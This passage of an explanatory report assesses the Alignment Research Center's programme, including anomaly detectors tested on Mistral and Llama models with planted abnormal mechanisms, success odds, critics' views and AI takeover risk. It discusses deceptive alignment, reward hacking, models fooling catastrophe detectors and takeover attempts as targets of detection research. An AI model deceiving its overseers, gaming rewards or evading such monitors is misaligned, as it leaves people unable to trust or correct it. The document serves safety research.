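| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
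| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some of the scores were low because Llama never properly learned two different behaviors on several tasks, so there was nothing to detect. In the population task, the correct answers to the easy and hard questions also happened to be very different. The sentiment task is a clearer failure of the detectors, because the models had learned both behaviors and the average detector still did no better than chance.

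The detectors did about as well on questions where Bob's rule gave the same answer as Alice. This is encouraging, because checking the answers alone would reveal nothing in those cases. But the detectors may have been responding to some other difference between the two groups of names rather than to a faulty rule.

These detectors learn from samples what activations usually look like and flag any that differ. They don't use heuristic arguments or explain why the model gives its answer, and they break ARC's rule against generalizing from observed behavior. A few detectors came closer to ARC's idea by estimating how much each part of the network affected the answer, but they did worse overall. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether ARC's version would work, but they show that an abnormal mechanism doesn't always leave an obvious trace in the activations, even in a simple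 case where the researchers created the mechanism themselves. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors might be useful where mistakes do little harm, but not yet where the stakes are high.

### On hold in 2026

In 2022, ARC spent about a third of its research time on how it would detect anomalies once it had explanations. In 2023, Xu told Filan that the most likely outcome was "we just get nothing". He thought that if the approach worked at all, it would probably solve both deceptive alignment and eliciting latent knowledge.

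In 2026, Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center thought the hope sounded sensible in English, but that nobody had turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. The backdoor game is well defined, but it replaces "an abnormal mechanism" with a small difference in outputs and a random trigger. Winer writes that he can't begin to say how mechanistic anomaly detection would work, and he doesn't get the sense that anyone else at ARC can either. He lists it as optional in his outline of ARC's plan.

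Many of his colleagues are still optimistic that it is possible, and Winer thinks a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. He doesn't describe a result that supports their optimism. For now the work is mostly on hold while ARC tries to understand why models achieve a low loss. That order makes sense, because ARC needs an explanation before it can check whether that explanation applies to a new output. But it leaves ARC without a worked-out way to handle a model that can fool its catastrophe detector.

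## What ARC and its critics have said would count as success or failure

When Christiano announced his return to ARC in the summer of 2026, he gave it about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes the work of ARC's researchers obsolete. He called the program a specific and falsifiable bet. If it was going to fail, he thought there was a significant chance that ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months.

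### Christiano's odds

Christiano defines success by three conditions:

1. ARC can automatically and efficiently find explanations for the behavior of trained models.
2. The methods also work on models trained on real-world data, where ARC has to separate learning about the environment from testing the model's computational machinery.
3. The explanations lead to mechanistic estimates of the quality ARC is aiming for. These include answers to questions that are out of reach for sampling but should be easy for anyone who understood the model.

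He thinks the first of ARC's two bets, that good explanations exist, is very likely to be correct, and the second, that finding them is tractable, is less likely than not. If we take these chances as 90 percent and 45 percent, the chance that both bets are correct is about 40 percent. For the overall chance of success to be 10 percent, everything else would then have to go right about one time in four. ARC could therefore learn to explain trained networks and still fail, because its methods didn't extend to real data or because time ran out.

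Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. He sees the program as a backup plan that matters most if existing methods of aligning and controlling AI break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He thinks there is a 20 to 30 percent chance of that.

### Results that would count along the way

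Some nearer-term tests could show whether the program is on track. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center wants worked examples of finding structure in simple models of computation and turning it into advice for an estimator. He writes that good examples would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag". He doesn't say how long the failure would have to continue, so the test has no deadline.

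Christiano gave a more detailed test when a reader asked about the small neural network that the chess program Stockfish uses to evaluate positions. He divided the task into two steps:

1. Take a chess position and suppose that both sides play random moves from there. Estimate the probability that White wins, more accurately than sampling would. This step involves no neural network, and Christiano thinks it is probably very tractable.
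2. Explain why the network's evaluations are correlated with the outcomes of such games.

He said that completing the second step would be a huge deal for ARC, perhaps halfway to explaining a language model. The first step is the more useful test for now. ARC considers it tractable, and it doesn't require explaining a trained network, so making no progress on it would be a bad sign.

Matolcsi said in advance what result would change his mind. If ARC developed a method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, he would be extremely impressed and surprised, and would have some hope that it could extend to realistic models. If the method worked for only one task, he would want to look at the details before changing his view much. ARC's results on networks that find the second-largest number don't meet this test, because ARC analyzed two small networks separately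 and by hand, and both perform the same task.

ARC has also made two commitments that would make a failure harder to excuse. Christiano says it is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training. ARC also now aims to explain everything in a purely computational setting, where it can't blame a failure on facts about the world that nobody could derive. Christiano expects that if the program fails, it will probably fail in these well-defined settings too. If he is right, researchers could discover the failure without testing the methods on real data.

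The first bet is harder to test. The potential counterexample that most worries Matolcsi is the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square tables of +1s and −1s in which every two rows are perpendicular. According to the conjecture, such a table exists for every size that is a multiple of four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC could not find a simple argument for it. Matolcsi says ARC is therefore more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation nobody has found. Even a long, unilluminating proof of the conjecture wouldn't show that the bet was wrong, because someone could still find a simpler explanation later.

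### Past aims and what became of them

ARC has restated its aims several times. In 2022, it wanted an estimator that satisfied a list of formal properties, and a way to detect abnormal mechanisms. Late in 2024, it still said it wanted to formalize explanations so that it could identify when a new input might lead to anomalous behavior. In 2025, it adopted the goal of outperforming sampling, which it called more concrete than its previous goals and more directly tied to useful applications.

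| Stated aim | When | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A general estimator with six desirable properties | 2022 | Postponed; nobody has found one |
| Detecting outputs produced by an abnormal mechanism | 2022–2024 | Mostly on hold |
| Finding explanations by using gradient descent to minimize surprise | 2024 | Not achieved; ARC now favors some form of compression |
| Estimating rare outputs of small language models | 2024 | The method based on ARC's ideas did worse than searching for inputs, and ARC moved to random networks |
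| Explaining small networks trained on algorithmic tasks | 2024–2025 | Achieved for 10 weights, more or less for 32, not for 432 |
| Matching sampling on random networks | 2025 | Achieved for wide networks, on average over the weights |
| Matching sampling on a network with one trained layer | 2025 | Partial progress, with no complete solution in 2025 |

The clearest successes are on networks with random weights or very few weights. The unfinished aims mostly require ARC to find structure that training has produced, or to use that structure once found.

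Matolcsi says ARC put aside the 2022 project of creating a formal language for all heuristic arguments so that it could concentrate on what matters more immediately for neural networks. ARC hasn't abandoned the project, and Matolcsi thinks creating such a language would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics.

### Sharper questions or a moving target

One could see these changes as ARC learning to ask better questions. A researcher at ARC wrote that its conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen since first interning there in 2022. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a physicist who had been unsure how to test ARC's earlier ideas found the new agenda tractable on small problems, though he had spent only two weeks there, at Winer's invitation. ARC's purpose also stayed the same. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton presented the matching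 sampling principle as ARC's hope for solving the same problem it had studied in language models.

The new standard is also harder to satisfy than the old ones. Anyone can compare an estimate with sampling, and Wu and colleagues reported where their method did worse than sampling as well as where it did better. A group that only wanted a standard it could meet would probably not have chosen to compete with sampling, which works on every network and is easy to use.

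A skeptic could reply that ARC has repeatedly put off the hardest part, explaining a large trained network, because each new aim has given it something useful to do first. ARC replaced its earlier aims without achieving them, and its experiments moved from language models to untrained networks. The skeptic could add that ARC's aims have become less specific, which makes them harder to fail. Hilton himself wrote in 2024 that ARC had focused too much on one very specific idea of what an explanation should be, and that its research was becoming less specific.

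Both interpretations are partly right. ARC has sharpened its question about the estimator, since it now has a clear standard and has met it in some cases. In the search for explanations, ARC has moved its target from formal properties to surprise to compression, and it has not yet met any of these standards on a network of more than a few dozen weights. Studying random networks first makes sense, but four years of work on estimators provides little evidence about whether the search for explanations will succeed.

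### Whether the foundation can support the plan

The most fundamental criticism came from a reader of ARC's 2024 overview, which included a diagram of ARC's projects with heuristic explanations at the root and everything else depending on them. The reader thought that studying independence assumptions was productive, but saw no strong evidence that this work belonged at the root.

The reader compared ARC with Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to build a theory of all of physics from cellular automata, which are simple programs that update a grid of cells. A diagram can show such a theory leading to great advances in science without giving any reason to believe the theory is right. Heuristic arguments could be useful without being the foundation of a theory of neural networks, just as cellular automata can be interesting without being the foundation of physics.

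The reader also wanted ARC to test which independence assumptions work in practice. For example, an image classifier has to deal with the random texture of a cat's fur, but ARC had no proposal for which of the classifier's components to treat as independent to capture that randomness. The reader thought a healthy field should have at least some ideas at this level.

Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read, and didn't claim to rebut it fully. He was comfortable defending the general idea that explanations should be mathematical, but was less attached to ARC's specific ideas about their form. He acknowledged that many outsiders would put ARC in the same category as Wolfram. He thought ARC had to balance persuading skeptics against acting on its own convictions.

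Hilton also argued that conventional research on the internals of networks had done little to beat simple baselines on practical tasks. The reader thought this was the wrong test for a young science, because by the same standard Darwin would have deserved no credit until someone used his ideas to breed better crops. The reader preferred to judge the research by whether it had led to falsifiable predictions about how networks work.

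ARC has since answered part of the criticism by adopting sampling as its baseline and making estimates that can be falsified. But its strongest results are about random networks, so they don't show that independence is the right starting point for understanding trained ones.

### Matolcsi's overall assessment

Matolcsi gave the ambitious version of the plan roughly a 0 percent chance of working. He was nervous about sounding overconfident, but said that with stakes this high, he would have been obliged to keep working on it if he had thought the chance was any higher. He said people at ARC usually gave it 10 to 20 percent.

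He compared the program to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with the mathematicians and experimenters laying bricks in Liverpool and the conceptual researchers building the road in New York. The first group studied tiny networks, while the second planned how to use explanations that nobody yet knew how to write. He added that his colleagues were less pessimistic about the gap between the two groups' work, and that he had never fully understood Christiano's and Xu's thinking.

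He was kinder about the research itself, and thought there was a decent chance it would produce some useful technique even if it didn't solve alignment. If the big plan failed, he thought people should judge ARC's results as they would any other research on the internals of networks, without holding ARC's ambition against it. ARC supported him while he wrote the critique and announced the critique on its blog.

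Hilton thought a formal framework for heuristic arguments would be useful even if ARC's full plan failed. This fallback goal is a much weaker standard than Christiano's three conditions, and almost any progress could meet it. But Hilton also thought, sensibly, that ARC's top priority should be to find concrete points of disagreement and test them.

In 2026 Christiano told Matolcsi that ARC's answers to most of his questions had become bolder, less ambiguous and more falsifiable. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond, so he has not assessed the current version of the plan.

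Christiano gives the most ambitious goals a one-in-ten chance of success, and Matolcsi gives them essentially none. Since both expect failure, a failure would be little evidence of whose estimate was better. An early success, such as one method that explained several networks with different tasks, would be much stronger evidence.

At least one outside review sets a higher standard for ARC's program than ARC does. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a catalog of AI safety research, gives the current goal as predictions that are certifiably at least as accurate as sampling. It also suggests that success could lead to alignment methods that people can read and that come with worst-case guarantees. But ARC's explanations may be unreadable, and its matching sampling principle requires accuracy only on average.

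### Whether meeting the conditions would make AI safe

Some readers of Christiano's 2026 announcement doubted that even complete success would solve the alignment problem. One argued that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves and the situation they are in. The same literal response to an instruction could be helpful in one situation and negligent in another, so we could not tell which it was from the model's computation alone, even if we understood that computation perfectly.

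ARC answered a similar question by saying that one could ask the estimator how likely it was that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. That probability should rise sharply when the model began a takeover attempt, although the estimator would never report that the model was "trying" to take over. This method works only if an investigation would reveal the attempt.

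Christiano described the work in stages. ARC is now trying to explain purely computational behavior, for which it can define everything precisely. It would next turn to events in the world that people can easily observe and define. The last stage covers facts that nobody can define directly, such as whether a diamond is really in the vault. Christiano has some ideas about that stage but says they are far from a complete story. Winer says ARC has done little recent work on what an AI should be aligned to, which he considers the most neglected part of the agenda. He also says ARC won't be able to test methods for this for years. ARC could therefore make good progress on Christiano's three conditions without solving this part of the problem.

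### Events since August 2026

Christiano's announcement mentions the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and readers were discussing the announcement by September 9, so his window of 6 to 12 months runs from early 2027 to that summer. The second phase of AIcrowd's contest closed in October 2026, but the contest tests only the estimator, so it can't settle the second bet.

Christiano's later statements are mostly about how much time is left. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) notes OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own forecast ranges from several months to several years.

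Christiano sounded more worried by November. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published on November 16, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked him about the next year. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence in that time at about one in three if developers didn't slow down, and the risk of an AI takeover closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. In Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution themselves.

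ARC's 10 percent chance depends on finishing before AI overtakes its researchers. On Christiano's November figures, there is about a one in three chance that AI will overtake them by November 2027, only a few months after his window ends. Even if ARC passed its early tests in that time, it might have little time left to extend the methods to real models.

AI could also speed up the research. ARC already uses language models extensively and was hiring someone to automate more of its work. But Christiano warned in his announcement that AI systems' conceptual research might remain "slop" that looks good in the short term, and that people might struggle to check unfamiliar solutions quickly enough to trust them.
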